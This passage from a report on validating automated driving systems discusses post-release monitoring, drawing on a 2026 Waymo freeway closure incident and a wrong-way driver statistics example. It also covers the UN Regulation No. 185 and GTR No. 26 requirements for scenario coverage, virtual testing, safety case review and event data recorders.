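Koopman and Wagner's plan includes monitoring the system after release, throughout its life. A 2026 freeway incident shows why crash counts are not enough for this monitoring. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, Fortune reported. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company said that no collisions or injuries resulted, so the incident would not have appeared in its injury statistics.

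After an incident like this, developers can turn the closure into a logical scenario in which the positions of cones, signs and patrol cars vary. To pass, the car must stay out of the closed area as well as avoid collisions. They can then run the scenario on the old software, to confirm that it reproduces the fault, and on the corrected version. They also need to search earlier drives for similar closures to estimate how often cars encounter them.

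Monitoring can reveal a wrong assumption before anyone is hurt. In the example, the developer expects 20 wrong-way drivers per 100 million miles, or one every 5 million miles. If the fleet meets five in its first 5 million miles, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the expected rate would produce five or more in that distance only 0.4% of the time. The best estimate of serious injuries from wrong-way drivers would rise from 2 to 10 per 100 million miles, and the claim of fewer than 10 in total would no longer hold.

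### What the rules ask of virtual tests

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved two regulations on automated driving with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale and recognizes approvals from other members. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a separate treaty whose parties include the United States and China.

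Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, member states have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the safety case as the core of the global regulation, in place of a single performance limit. Manufacturers must also show that their virtual tools are credible, and ISO/PAS 34506 can provide supporting evidence. A late amendment, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires them to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. Neither text relies on a fixed number of simulated miles.

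Regulation No. 185, quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, requires manufacturers to explain how they choose scenarios and which methods, metrics and targets they use to establish reasonable coverage of the operational design domain. Assessors check whether the combined results of virtual, track and road tests are enough to support the claims in the safety case. Coverage can include the driving skills the car demonstrated as well as the scenarios the testers supplied.

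Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, but the paragraphs it quotes count real-world results as one of the three sources of evidence. They also leave the choice of metrics and targets to the manufacturer. Zhao and colleagues' argument implies that a manufacturer that reaches its coverage target has to show separately that the remaining risk is acceptable.

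An authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, and a designated assessor may do so under the global regulation, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The reviewers also audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis and can order their own tests to confirm the results. These tests may be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's scope and capability, according to a European Commission proposal of April 2026 summarized by GlobalAutoRegs.

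After release, manufacturers must monitor and report on their vehicles' performance, and every vehicle needs a data recorder. The late amendment requires recording images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. These images would help engineers reconstruct a cut-in, but the recording could be too short if the software's decision depended on a pedestrian who had disappeared behind a van 20 seconds earlier.

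Twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, voted for the global regulation on June 24, and three abstained, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A vote in favor commits a country to consider the regulation under its own procedures, but not to adopt it. China told the forum that it was willing to implement the rules, and it also has a national standard, GB 44721-2026. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of applying for approval, so the virtual testing requirements will bind manufacturers there only if the government writes those requirements into law.
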